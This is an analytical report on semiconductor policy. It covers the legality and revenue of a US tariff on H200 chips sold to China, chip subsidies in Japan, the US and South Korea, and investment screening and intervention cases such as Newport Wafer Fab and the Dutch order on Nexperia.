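*Learning Resources* confirmed that Section 232 can support a tariff but did not decide whether this tariff adjusts imports in the sense the statute requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics could argue that the administration is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Lutnick had found that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, and taxing chips that will soon leave the country does little to reduce that dependence. The government's testing requirement brings those chips into the country. Trump had also announced the 25% payment two weeks before receiving Lutnick's report.

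Defenders of the tariff can answer that it may fall on some domestic buyers, and that companies can avoid it by making the chips in the United States, as Lutnick wanted. Courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that practice. The government therefore has a reasonable chance of winning on this point, even though the tariff is poorly suited to reducing dependence on imports.

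ECRA bans fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Opponents can argue that this ban covers a tariff imposed under another statute, because the tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day, for the same two chips, after Trump had announced them as one arrangement. Defenders can reply that the tariff is due on import, whether or not anyone has applied for a licence, and that an H200 made in Arizona would need the same licence but owe no tariff.

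No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban. Its wording slightly supports the government's position on the tariff, because the ban refers to stages in handling an application and customs charges the tariff at a separate point. The 15% share was more open to legal challenge because officials attached it to the licences themselves.

Congress could amend Section 232 or ECRA to permit the payment, but it cannot authorise a tax on exports, because the Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

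The government's best argument is that it taxes the chips when they enter the country, at a rate that would also apply to some chips that stay. But the Supreme Court has considered more than where a tax is collected. It has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened exporting directly, but allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exported because that tax did not single out exports. A tariff on two chip models, with exemptions for most domestic uses and no refund on export, looks more like the taxes the Court rejected.

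The government may also charge exporters for services, but the charge has to match the service reasonably well. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a harbour tax on exports because the government had based it on the value of the cargo. The chip tariff has the same weakness, since doubling the price of an H200 would double the payment without making the laboratory test any more expensive. The administration does not appear to have defended the tariff as a charge for services.

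In November 2026 Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, began investigating what their letter called an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Their constitutional argument is stronger than the opposing one, but a court may never rule on it because it is unclear who has standing to sue.

### How much money it has raised

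Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and prominent critic of Trump, reports that customs statistics list $955 million in tariffs assessed on these chips through early November 2026. This is the amount customs charged, which may differ from the amount it received. Taylor attributes $600 million to $820 million of it to Nvidia. The lower figure is 25% of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips Nvidia sold to China between August and October.

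At a 25% rate, $955 million implies imports worth $3.8 billion. The imports beyond Nvidia's sales could include AMD's chips, H200s that Nvidia had imported but not yet sold, and chips for buyers the exemptions don't cover.

The customs figure is another reason to doubt the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If each chip was priced at $25,000, the tariff on that many would have been $3.75 billion, almost four times what customs assessed.

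Income from the tariff may not grow much soon. Nvidia's outlook for the quarter after October assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So far the tariff has raised the equivalent of about 0.3% of the $317.8 billion in gross customs duties the government collected in fiscal 2026.

### Plans for wider chip tariffs

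The broader tariffs that Lutnick recommended were still being planned in early September 2026. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* describes a plan that might also cover games consoles, with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking. On 2 September, Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy that would exempt companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

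The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan shows how such relief might work. While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip plant, it may import chips up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the plant is complete.

The administration also has to decide whether to keep the data-centre exemption. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick owed Trump an update on the data-centre market by 1 July and that the Commerce Department had not published one by late August. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, that taxing data centres at 25% would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an interest in a high number, but $90 billion is plausible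 in scale, because a 25% tariff on all those processing units would come to about $72 billion a year if imports continued at the rate of early 2026.

### Does payment weaken the security control?

The main objection to the arrangement is that a payment doesn't reduce the risk. A Chinese military laboratory that gained the use of an H200 would find it just as useful whether or not Nvidia had paid the US government $7,500. Huang's account of the negotiation supports this objection, because the rate fell from 50% to 25% without any change in the chip or its likely buyers. The rate therefore can't have been a measure of the danger.

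Taking payment in exchange for export permission also makes the American position harder to defend abroad. The US government wants the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for the sake of security. Dutch and Japanese officials can now reply that the United States allows sales of its own chips and takes a quarter of the value.

Still, payment has not replaced the security review. The State Department held up licences for weeks after Trump announced the sales, BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, and the B200 remains under a presumption of denial. The payments also add too little to the federal budget to be much of a reason to approve a licence. The greater danger is that a president who has bargained over the H200 will also bargain over a more powerful chip.

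Supporters reply that the payment recovers money for taxpayers and keeps American leverage over Chinese buyers. The tariff has raised $955 million, about four times the fiscal 2026 budget of BIS. Their argument would be stronger if the money paid for checks on the buyers. Mayer Brown reports that Congress set aside at least $10 million, equal to about 1% of the tariff revenue, to enforce the limits on who may use AI chips and for what. Taylor could find no public account of how the administration has used the proceeds.

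The claim about leverage is weaker, because the leverage comes from the licence. BIS could stop the sales, or threaten to, without charging anything. The tariff may even reduce American influence by making Nvidia's chips more expensive relative to Huawei's. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, the $30,000 chip in the example would cost $37,500. Nvidia could absorb the tariff, since its gross margin across all products is about 75%, but then the tariff would reduce its profit without changing what the Chinese buyer pays or receives.

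## Subsidies with conditions in Japan, the United States and South Korea

Export controls and tariffs can keep chips from a buyer, but a country that fears losing its own supply needs factories. Japan, the United States and South Korea all help companies pay for factories in return for commitments about what the companies will make or where they will expand. Of the three, Japan sets out these terms most fully. Its Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2022, covers the whole process from choosing a product to withdrawing support.

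### What the Japanese Act provides

The Act has four parts. The first supports the supply of specified critical products. Makers of these products may receive aid, and aid for chip factories comes under this part. The second lets ministries vet important equipment before operators of essential infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, install it. The third supports the development of critical technologies, and the fourth keeps sensitive patent applications secret.

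Article 5 of Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security Through Integrated Implementation* (2022, Japanese Law Translation) allows control measures only "to the extent found to be reasonably necessary to ensure national security". In June 2026 the economic-security minister, Kimi Onoda, told parliament that companies should be free by default and controls kept to the minimum necessary, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*. This limit matters more for equipment vetting than for subsidies, because companies choose whether to apply for grants.

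The supply scheme starts with Article 7, under which the cabinet designates products that meet three conditions. First, people's survival must depend on the product, or daily life or the economy must depend on it widely. Second, Japan must rely too heavily on outside sources for the product or its inputs, or be likely to do so. Third, support must be particularly necessary to prevent harm from "action taken from the outside". That wording covers an export ban or a blockade but not an earthquake in Taiwan, though a factory built with the aid would help in any of these cases.

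The responsible minister then publishes a policy for each product under Article 8, and companies submit plans under Article 9. A plan gives the project's aims, timetable and funding, and describes how the company currently buys and supplies the product. Before approving a plan, the minister must find that it fits the policy, that the financing is adequate and that the company can protect its information. The company must also be likely to take supporting measures, such as responding to a shortage or investing to keep up capacity. Competitors that apply together must show that their plan preserves proper competition.

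Approval makes a company eligible for a grant. NEDO, a state technology agency, pays the grants for chips and cloud computing from a fund of about ¥2.17 trillion that runs to fiscal 2030. Each grant covers half or a third of a project's cost. The state can also subsidise the interest on a bank loan. Under Article 13, the state-owned Japan Finance Corporation can lend to a bank, which lends the money on to the company.

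Article 12 requires a progress report every year. If a company departs from its plan, the minister can withdraw approval under Article 11, and the terms of the grant determine whether it has to repay the money. Ministry officials also meet NEDO weekly to go through individual chip projects, according to METI's *安定供給確保支援事業（半導体）* (2025).

If companies' plans are not enough, Article 44 lets the minister stockpile the product or take other measures. When outside action causes a shortage of something vital to survival, the minister can sell from the stockpile at the price that applied before prices surged. *2025年における経済安全保障法制の整備に係る最新動向* (松本, 鈴木 and 石川, 2025) describes a proposal under which the state would build a facility and a private company would run it. For chips, the government has so far relied on companies' own plans.

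By 19 May 2026 ministers had approved 149 plans, including 27 for semiconductors and 11 for cloud computing. The budget for all 16 designated products was ¥2.56 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *第５回サプライチェーン強靱化に関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026). The Secretariat's review, *サプライチェーン強靱化の取組フォローアップ(2025年度)* (2025), put promised aid lower, at a maximum of ¥1.44 trillion towards projects worth about ¥4 trillion.

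### Canon's machines and Sakura Internet's cloud

Canon's plan shows how the Act supports a supplier of chipmaking equipment. METI's *経済安全保障推進法に基づく認定供給確保計画一覧* dates the approval to 16 June 2023, and METI (2024) puts the project's total cost at ¥33.3 billion. The state offered up to a third of this, ¥11.1 billion. Canon promised capacity to make 126 lithography machines a year from April 2026, 71 of them i-line and 55 the more precise KrF type.

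Both types print much coarser patterns than ASML's immersion and EUV scanners, so they can't make the logic die of an AI chip. But i-line machines also print wiring for advanced packaging, which AI chips need. Canon opened a new lithography factory in Utsunomiya in July 2025, several months earlier than planned. The government's reviews give results by product, not by company, so they don't show whether Canon has reached the promised output.

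Japan aids AI computing under a different designation, "cloud programs", which also covers advanced computers. Sakura Internet, an Osaka-based cloud company, won approval in June 2023 for up to ¥6.8 billion in aid to install about 2,000 Nvidia H100s in Hokkaido. In April 2024 METI approved up to ¥50.1 billion more for an expansion costing about ¥100 billion. Sakura promised a total of 18.9 exaflops (18.9 billion billion operations per second) by the end of 2027, equal to the 16-bit computing power of about 19,000 H100s.

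Sakura finished installing the first 2,000 in August 2024. Cloud computing as a whole has gone better than most of the scheme. The Cabinet Secretariat found in October 2025 that ministers had already approved all the plans needed to meet the cloud target, and that strong demand had brought some investment forward.

These plans reduce Japan's dependence on foreign cloud companies, but not on foreign chips. Sakura's H100s are an American design that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If supply stopped, the installed machines would keep running, but Sakura couldn't expand or replace them. The plans are also small compared with the 150,000 chips that US officials approved for Tencent alone.

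### The larger subsidies under other laws

Most Japanese money for advanced logic and memory chip plants comes under a law promoting 5G networks, rather than the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. Parliament amended the 5G law to allow this, effective March 2022. METI's *計画申請等に関するQ＆A* (2025) confirms that chips covered by the 5G law cannot also qualify as "conventional semiconductors" under the 2022 Act. METI's *半導体に関する最近の政策動向について* (2024) lists the aid amounts and promised output for the first three plants under the 5G law. All three companies had to promise at least ten years of continuous production.

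| Project | Law | Maximum aid (billion yen) | Promised capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto (logic) | 5G promotion law | 476 | 55,000 wafers a month |
| Kioxia, Yokkaichi (flash memory) | 5G promotion law | 92.9 | 105,000 wafers a month |
| Micron, Hiroshima (DRAM) | 5G promotion law | 46.5 | 40,000 wafers a month |
| Canon (lithography machines) | Economic Security Promotion Act | 11.1 | 126 machines a year |
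| Sakura Internet (AI computing) | Economic Security Promotion Act | 56.9 | 18.9 exaflops |

Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre logic chips in Hokkaido, has a third source of support. METI pays for its development work from a research fund originally set up for post-5G technology. A 2025 amendment to Japan's information-processing law also lets a state agency buy shares in the company. By the end of fiscal 2025, the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, more than the total of ¥1.44 trillion promised across all industries under the 2022 Act as of the October 2025 review.

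The gap is likely to widen. The Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025) allots ¥1.2 trillion to a separate programme for AI and semiconductors in fiscal 2026. METI's *経済安全保障政策に係るアップデート* (2026) lists only ¥12.5 billion of new supply-chain funding under the Act in the initial budget for the same year, though a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 had added about ¥169 billion.

Japan's longer-term figures are much larger, but they are totals for public and private investment rather than subsidy budgets. *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a strategy for ¥370 trillion of such investment through fiscal 2040. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) reports that ¥101.6 trillion of this is for AI and chips.

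### Conditions against technology leakage

A subsidised company could take its new technology abroad and recreate the dependence the subsidy was meant to reduce. To limit this risk, the Japanese government added conditions in March 2024 for approving plans in semiconductors and four other industries. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's review, a company must limit access to its core technology to as few employees as possible and pay those employees well enough that they are less likely to leave. It must also obtain a confidentiality pledge from anyone who does leave, try to get staff to agree not to join a competitor, and require similar precautions from its suppliers.

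A company must also consult METI before some dealings with other companies or countries, including transferring core technology, developing it jointly and expanding a foreign plant's capacity for the product by more than 10%. An expansion is exempt if the host country consumes at least 85% of the plant's output. The duty to consult applies only if the company knows of a risk of forced transfer or leakage, or if METI has raised one, so a company that doesn't look for risks will seldom have to consult.

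The review found no reported leaks from approved projects. The companies themselves supply those reports, so this is weak evidence that the conditions work.

### The 2026 amendment

Japan's parliament passed a broad amendment on 10 June 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 June as Act No. 38, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's legislative record. The changes to the supply scheme must take effect within six months of promulgation, by 17 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026) says the other changes start in stages, the last up to 18 months after promulgation.

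The amendment extends aid to services needed to make a critical product usable, such as laying undersea cables or launching satellites. Draft guidelines exclude general freight because it serves too many other goods. A specialised service for chip factories might qualify if Japan depended too heavily on foreign providers.

Ministers also gain the power to ask for cooperation when a supplier plans to close, sell or relocate a business. For example, under the draft guidelines, a minister could ask a prospective buyer of an approved company to postpone or abandon the takeover. The new articles only let the minister ask, and stopping a foreign buyer would require the investment-screening powers in FEFTA. Still, a company that hopes for grants may find such a request hard to refuse. Members of the government's expert panel warned against burdening business excessively.

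Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) reports that the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation will make subordinated investments in projects abroad, which means it will take losses before private investors do. If the bank put ¥3 billion into a ¥10 billion project and private investors supplied the rest, the bank would bear all of a ¥2 billion loss. The amendment names no industries, but Edelman Global Advisory, a consultancy, says that related government discussions point to semiconductors, among others.

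The arrangement could tempt companies to pass their worst projects to the state. Officials told parliament that the government would not support businesses likely to make permanent losses, and both houses asked the government to consider how it would disclose any losses. The Communist Party opposed the amendment on broader grounds. Its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, argued in *経済安保法改定が成立* (2026) that the law mobilises companies and researchers for the government's security strategy and follows the United States in dividing the world economy into blocs. Most other parties, including the largest opposition party, voted for the amendment.

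### The CHIPS Act and the Intel shareholding

The US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. The Commerce Department pays the grants in instalments as companies reach agreed milestones. By the end of 2024 it had awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung.

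The Act is stricter than Japan's about expansion abroad. For ten years, a recipient may not raise the capacity of an advanced plant in China or another country of concern by more than 5%. The limit for plants making older kinds of chips is 10%, and a recipient may build a new such plant only if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in the host country. Japan's leakage conditions use the same 10% and 85% figures to trigger a consultation, whereas an American recipient that breaks the limits can lose its entire grant. Commerce can also recover the money if a recipient knowingly does certain joint research with a foreign entity of concern or licenses sensitive technology to one.

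These limits matter most for Samsung and SK Hynix, which accepted American grants and run large memory plants in China. Intel's grant shows how far an administration can rewrite a grant's conditions after awarding it.

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to turn Intel's aid into shares. The government received 433.3 million shares, a stake of about 10%, at $20.47 each. It paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for making secure military chips. Counting the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, the government paid about $25.60 a share, slightly more than the market price of $24.80 on the day of the announcement.

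The government took no seat on Intel's board, but it received a right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its factory business falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling the factories. In exchange, the government gave up its rights to recover the first $2.2 billion and to share in the project's profits. Intel no longer had to meet the original construction milestones to receive the rest of the money, although limits on share buybacks and expansion in certain countries remained.

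The administration argued that taxpayers should profit if Intel recovers. A shareholding serves that aim better than a grant, which returns nothing directly. But a shareholding is a worse way to get factories built. Under the old terms, Commerce could withhold money if Intel failed to build, whereas a shareholder that has already paid gains nothing by harming the company. The government also now owns part of a company whose exports and competitors it regulates.

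### South Korea's tax credits and supply-chain fund

South Korea relies more on tax relief than on grants to particular companies. Since 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20% of qualifying investment in chip facilities from their tax bills, and small companies 30%. Any company with qualifying investment can claim the credit, so ministers do not have to compare rival plans. A 2022 law on strategic industries speeds up permits and provides infrastructure for designated industrial zones. In January 2026 the National Assembly passed a special law for semiconductors that adds a dedicated budget account and support for power and water supplies.

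South Korea's 2024 supply-chain law resembles the Japanese Act more closely. The government designates items important to economic security, monitors them for signs of shortage and supports companies that diversify their suppliers, partly through a fund at the state export-import bank. South Korea had good reason to want such a system after Japan tightened export licensing in 2019 on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. In 2021, Chinese restrictions also left the country short of urea for diesel trucks.

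South Korea also starts from a stronger position because Samsung and SK Hynix already make most of the world's HBM. Supporting them protects the kind of indispensability that Japan's government is seeking. Japan Herald's *South Korea plans $518B AI chip manufacturing hub* reports that the two companies plan to invest a combined 800 trillion won in a new manufacturing hub in the southwest.

### Capacity, delay and cost

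Japan's most visible success is TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, which began mass production in December 2024, as planned. JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a policy paper from Japan's electronics industry association, credits the plant with large economic benefits and notes that Rapidus has produced a 2-nanometre prototype. JEITA represents companies that benefit from the subsidies, but the plant and the prototype are both real. The prototype shows that Rapidus can make some working devices, but the company has yet to show that it can make them in volume at a price customers will pay. It plans to start mass production in 2027.

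Progress under the Economic Security Promotion Act has become less smooth. The Cabinet Secretariat's reviews classified the plans for all products as follows, with slightly different categories in the two years:

| Progress | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of schedule | 3 | 9 |
| On schedule | 62 | 64 |
| Slightly delayed, final date unchanged | 7 | 25 |
| Delayed, final date changed | 1 | 18 |
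| Unable to continue | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 121 |

The share of plans on or ahead of schedule fell from 88% to 60%, but 98 of the 121 plans were still expected to finish on their original dates. Causes of the delays included labour shortages, higher material costs and the bankruptcy of a company that was due to supply technology. For chips, the main problem was weak demand, especially from makers of electric cars, and subsidising part of a factory does not guarantee buyers for its chips.

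Projects in the United States have also been delayed. Intel pushed back its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, and Samsung postponed its Texas plant from 2024 to 2026. But TSMC started volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, earlier than the 2025 start it had at one point expected.

The ¥476 billion in aid for the Kumamoto plant comes to about ¥72,000 ($450) per wafer if the plant runs at full capacity for ten years and produces 6.6 million wafers. At half capacity, the aid would be about $900 per wafer. TSMC has told investors that, even with government support, its overseas factories will reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points a year at first and three to four later.

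Japan's main target measures domestic chip sales, not dependence. The government wants these sales to reach ¥15 trillion in 2030, three times the earlier ¥5 trillion, and JEITA reports a new target of ¥40 trillion in 2040. JEITA also puts the world market at ¥50 trillion in 2020 and expected it to reach about ¥151 trillion in 2026, four years earlier than forecast. Tripling sales would therefore only keep Japan's share at about 10%, and that share would fall if the market kept growing until 2030.

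### Continued dependence on Taiwan

These subsidies have not yet given Japan or the United States a full replacement for Taiwan in AI chips. The first Kumamoto plant makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, which suit cars and image sensors, whereas the H200 needs a 4-nanometre-class process. METI's *経済環境変化に応じた重要物資サプライチェーン強靱化支援事業（半導体）について* (2025) describes a second plant at 6 nanometres. In February 2026 TSMC said it would make 3-nanometre chips there instead, which would be advanced enough for AI processors.

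TSMC already makes logic for AI chips in Arizona, but the first Blackwell wafer made there, which it presented with Nvidia in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade of Taiwan would have stopped that chip as surely as one made entirely in Taiwan. Packaging plants in the United States would close this gap, but a country can make finished chips on its own only if it funds every scarce step.

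A TSMC plant in Japan or Arizona relies on processes and engineers from Taiwan, so it protects the chip supply less well against a long war there than against an earthquake. Rapidus and Intel would reduce dependence on TSMC itself, which is the best argument for supporting them despite their weaker record in making chips for other companies.

### Duplicate factories and chosen companies

Critics argue that governments are paying for the same capacity several times over, and power chips for electric cars support this argument. The Ministry of Finance's *国内投資・中小企業等* (2024) shows that Japanese companies hold about a quarter of the world power-chip market, divided among several makers, and METI has supported expansion by more than one of them. Demand then fell short of expectations, and Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon-carbide power chips that had been in line for up to $750 million under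 the CHIPS Act, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025.

Supporters reply that spare capacity is the purpose, since a country that wants protection against a blockade has to pay for factories it wouldn't otherwise need. This is reasonable if the spare factories can make what would be missing. Surplus power chips wouldn't help a data centre that had lost its supply of AI processors. Duplication is also less of a concern where demand is strong, as it was for memory in 2026. Governments can also coordinate. Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026) reports that Japan will help fund an American chip plant under the two countries' tariff agreement.

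The other common objection is that officials choose the winners. Rapidus had never sold a chip when it received its first subsidies, and Intel won the largest CHIPS Act award while losing ground to TSMC. Application rules can also favour large companies. METI's guidance normally requires a project that only packages conventional chips to cost at least ¥30 billion. JEITA's members have complained about the balance between technologies, and its *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2025年版* (2025) says that resources had gone mainly to advanced logic and calls for more attention to fields where Japan has stayed relatively competitive.

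Officials can answer that very few companies are able to build an advanced logic plant, so a neutral competition would have attracted much the same entrants. More companies can take on cheaper projects, and about 30% of the plans in the 2025 review involved small or medium-sized companies. In May 2026 METI also waived its size requirement for makers of microcontrollers and analogue chips that bring at least 30% of their overseas production back to Japan and meet other conditions.

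South Korea's tax credits mostly avoid the need for the government to choose which companies to support, but they pay companies for factories they would have built anyway. If half of the planned 800 trillion won of investment qualified for the 20% credit, the government would forgo 80 trillion won in tax, or about $52 billion. That is more than all the manufacturing grants in the CHIPS Act, and it would go to two of the most profitable chipmakers in the world.

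## Government intervention in chip companies

Subsidies influence only companies that want the money. A government that objects to who owns a chipmaker, or to what the owner is doing with the factories, needs the legal power to stop it. Most rich countries can now block takeovers through investment screening. Fewer have powers over a company that isn't being sold, and the Dutch government relied on a law from 1952 when it tried to keep Nexperia's production in Europe in 2025.

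### How ownership screening works

The UK's National Security and Investment Act has a fairly typical design. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, which include AI, computing hardware and the advanced materials used in many semiconductors. The buyer must notify again before its stake passes 50% or reaches 75%. If it fails to do so in any of these cases, the deal is void and the buyer can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

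Ministers can also call in deals that need no notification, including purchases of land, machinery or patents. They have five years from closing to do so, but only six months once they know about the deal. Officials look at what the target makes, who the buyer is and how much influence the buyer would gain. They can demand documents and summon witnesses. An initial review takes up to 30 working days and a full assessment up to 75 more, or longer if the buyer agrees.

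Ministers can then clear the deal, prohibit it, or attach conditions, such as keeping the buyer's staff out of a laboratory. If the deal has already closed, they can order the buyer to sell.

### Newport Wafer Fab

In July 2021 Nexperia, which already owned 14% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales, bought the rest. Nexperia is a Dutch company, but the Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. The UK Act did not come into force until January 2022, but it applies to deals made since November 2020. Ministers opened a review in May 2022, and on 16 November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab.

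Ministers issued the order because they feared that the Newport site might return to making compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and suit radar and fast communications. The ordinary silicon chips it was making had little to do with the decision. Ministers also thought the site's location could give Nexperia access to expertise in a nearby cluster of compound-semiconductor companies, and could keep those companies out of future national-security projects. Nexperia said it had offered remedies that met these concerns.

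The American chipmaker Vishay bought the factory for $177 million in March 2024, about twice what Nexperia had reportedly paid, though Nexperia had also invested in the site. The sale achieved the order's immediate aim. Because the factory and its workers were in Wales, Nexperia could not easily move the factory elsewhere, and a new owner could take over a working business.

But Nexperia had owned the whole site for 32 months by then. If a government refuses a deal before it closes, the buyer learns little and both companies carry on as before. Once the deal has closed, the buyer's engineers can study the processes and get to know the staff, and they keep that knowledge even if the government later forces a sale. The UK government now has a better chance of acting early, because a similar purchase today would probably need approval in advance.

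### Screening in the United States and Japan

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign acquisitions of US companies. It also reviews some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor would gain a board seat or access to technical secrets. The parties must notify the committee of some of these deals, including many in which the investor would need an export licence to receive the target's technology. The committee has 45 days to review a deal and usually another 45 to investigate it. It can impose conditions, but only the president can block a deal or order a sale.

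American officials also sometimes act late. In April 2024 HieFo paid about $3 million for Emcore's business in indium phosphide chips, which are used in lasers for fibre-optic links. Twenty months later, in January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business, citing evidence that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. Screening by value alone could miss a deal this small, which is why many governments also screen by technology.

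The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese chip companies. Under Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, an American venture fund cannot buy a stake in a Shanghai chip designer if the designer's chips meet the performance thresholds in entry 3A090 of the export-control list. If the chips are less powerful, the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. The Treasury does not approve deals in advance, so the fund must work out which rule applies.

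The outbound investment statute that Congress passed in December 2025 gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Both sets of rules aim mainly at the advice and contacts that American investors bring, which are much harder for Chinese state funds to replace than the money.

Japan's screening under FEFTA starts at a far smaller stake. A foreign investor normally needs clearance before buying 1% of a listed company in a designated industry, and the government added chipmaking equipment to those industries in 2023. Passive investors can avoid the requirement if they stay off the board and away from secret technology, with extra conditions in the most sensitive industries. Ministers can extend the 30-day waiting period to five months.

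The low threshold suits equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron, because an activist fund that owns only a few per cent of a listed company can press it to sell a division. Formal orders are very rare. Ministers issued the first in 2008, against a British fund that wanted to increase its stake in a power company. They influence investments mostly through conditions that investors accept during the review.

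In all these systems, a transaction triggers a review. The Dutch screening law took effect in June 2023 and covers earlier deals only back to September 2020, so it did not cover Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia. Even without that cut-off, such a law would have been poorly suited to the situation in September 2025, when the Dutch government objected to the conduct of Nexperia's chief executive and nobody was buying the company.

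### The Dutch order of 30 September 2025

The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act early in the Cold War. The original text, printed in the official gazette as Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines goods to include land and intangible property, so it can cover a patent as well as a machine. A minister may forbid the holder of a good to change, move, use up or process it without written permission, or order the holder to alter or maintain it. An order can require action outside the kingdom.

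The original text also required the state to compensate holders for damage caused by an order, and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for deliberate violations. In 1952 the power covered war, the danger of war and related circumstances. The current version refers to preparing for emergencies, and no minister had used it before 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, gave his reasons in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The ministry had evidence that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned that was not part of Nexperia. In a second letter, dated 19 November (Dutch Ministry of Economic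 Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), Karremans added that there had been plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and laboratories once enough of these assets had moved.

The order barred Nexperia for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Saha (2025) reports in *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* that the company needed government approval to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions. The minister could also reverse decisions that harmed the company's future in Europe.

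The order let Wingtech keep its shares, gave the state no seat on the board, and left every factory free to keep making and exporting chips. Karremans described the state as a supervisor and rejected reports that it had taken control. That is a fair description of the order, though a company that can't replace a manager or move a production line without permission has lost some control over its own affairs.

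Karremans also said that he had acted without instructions from any other country and without consulting one. But US pressure was building. US officials warned at a meeting on 12 June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and its affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September, the day before the order.

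The timing doesn't prove that the Dutch acted at American request. US pressure may instead have given Zhang a reason to move assets before the restrictions arrived. The Amsterdam court later found indications that he had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions".

### The separate case in Amsterdam

A court suspended Zhang, though many accounts treat his suspension and the order as one government seizure. On 1 October, the day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate how Zhang was running the company. The chamber handles disputes inside companies and can take temporary measures if it finds good reason to doubt a company's management.

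The Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns those shares but can't vote them while the case lasts. Yuching kept control of one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

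| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act | Dutch company law |
| Who started it | The economy minister | Nexperia's own directors |
| Interest protected | Supply of chips to Europe | The company and its business |
| Main effect | Certain decisions need government approval | Zhang suspended, Wingtech's votes under an administrator |
| Position after 19 November 2025 | Suspended, with a duty to report transfers | Still in force |

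The minister's order and the court case were legally separate, and the court says that the order played no part in its decision. In practice, though, they supported each other. Karremans acknowledged in written answers to parliament that the state had joined the court case and backed the directors' requests (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He explained that the order depended on cooperation from Nexperia's board, which was more likely if the court suspended Zhang.

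Wingtech saw the court rulings and the minister's order as a single attack. According to Just Auto, it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, complaining that the first rulings came in a single day, without the court hearing its side, and that the state's involvement was improper. Its separate challenge to the minister's order went on hold after talks between Dutch and Chinese officials.

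### China's export block and the carmakers

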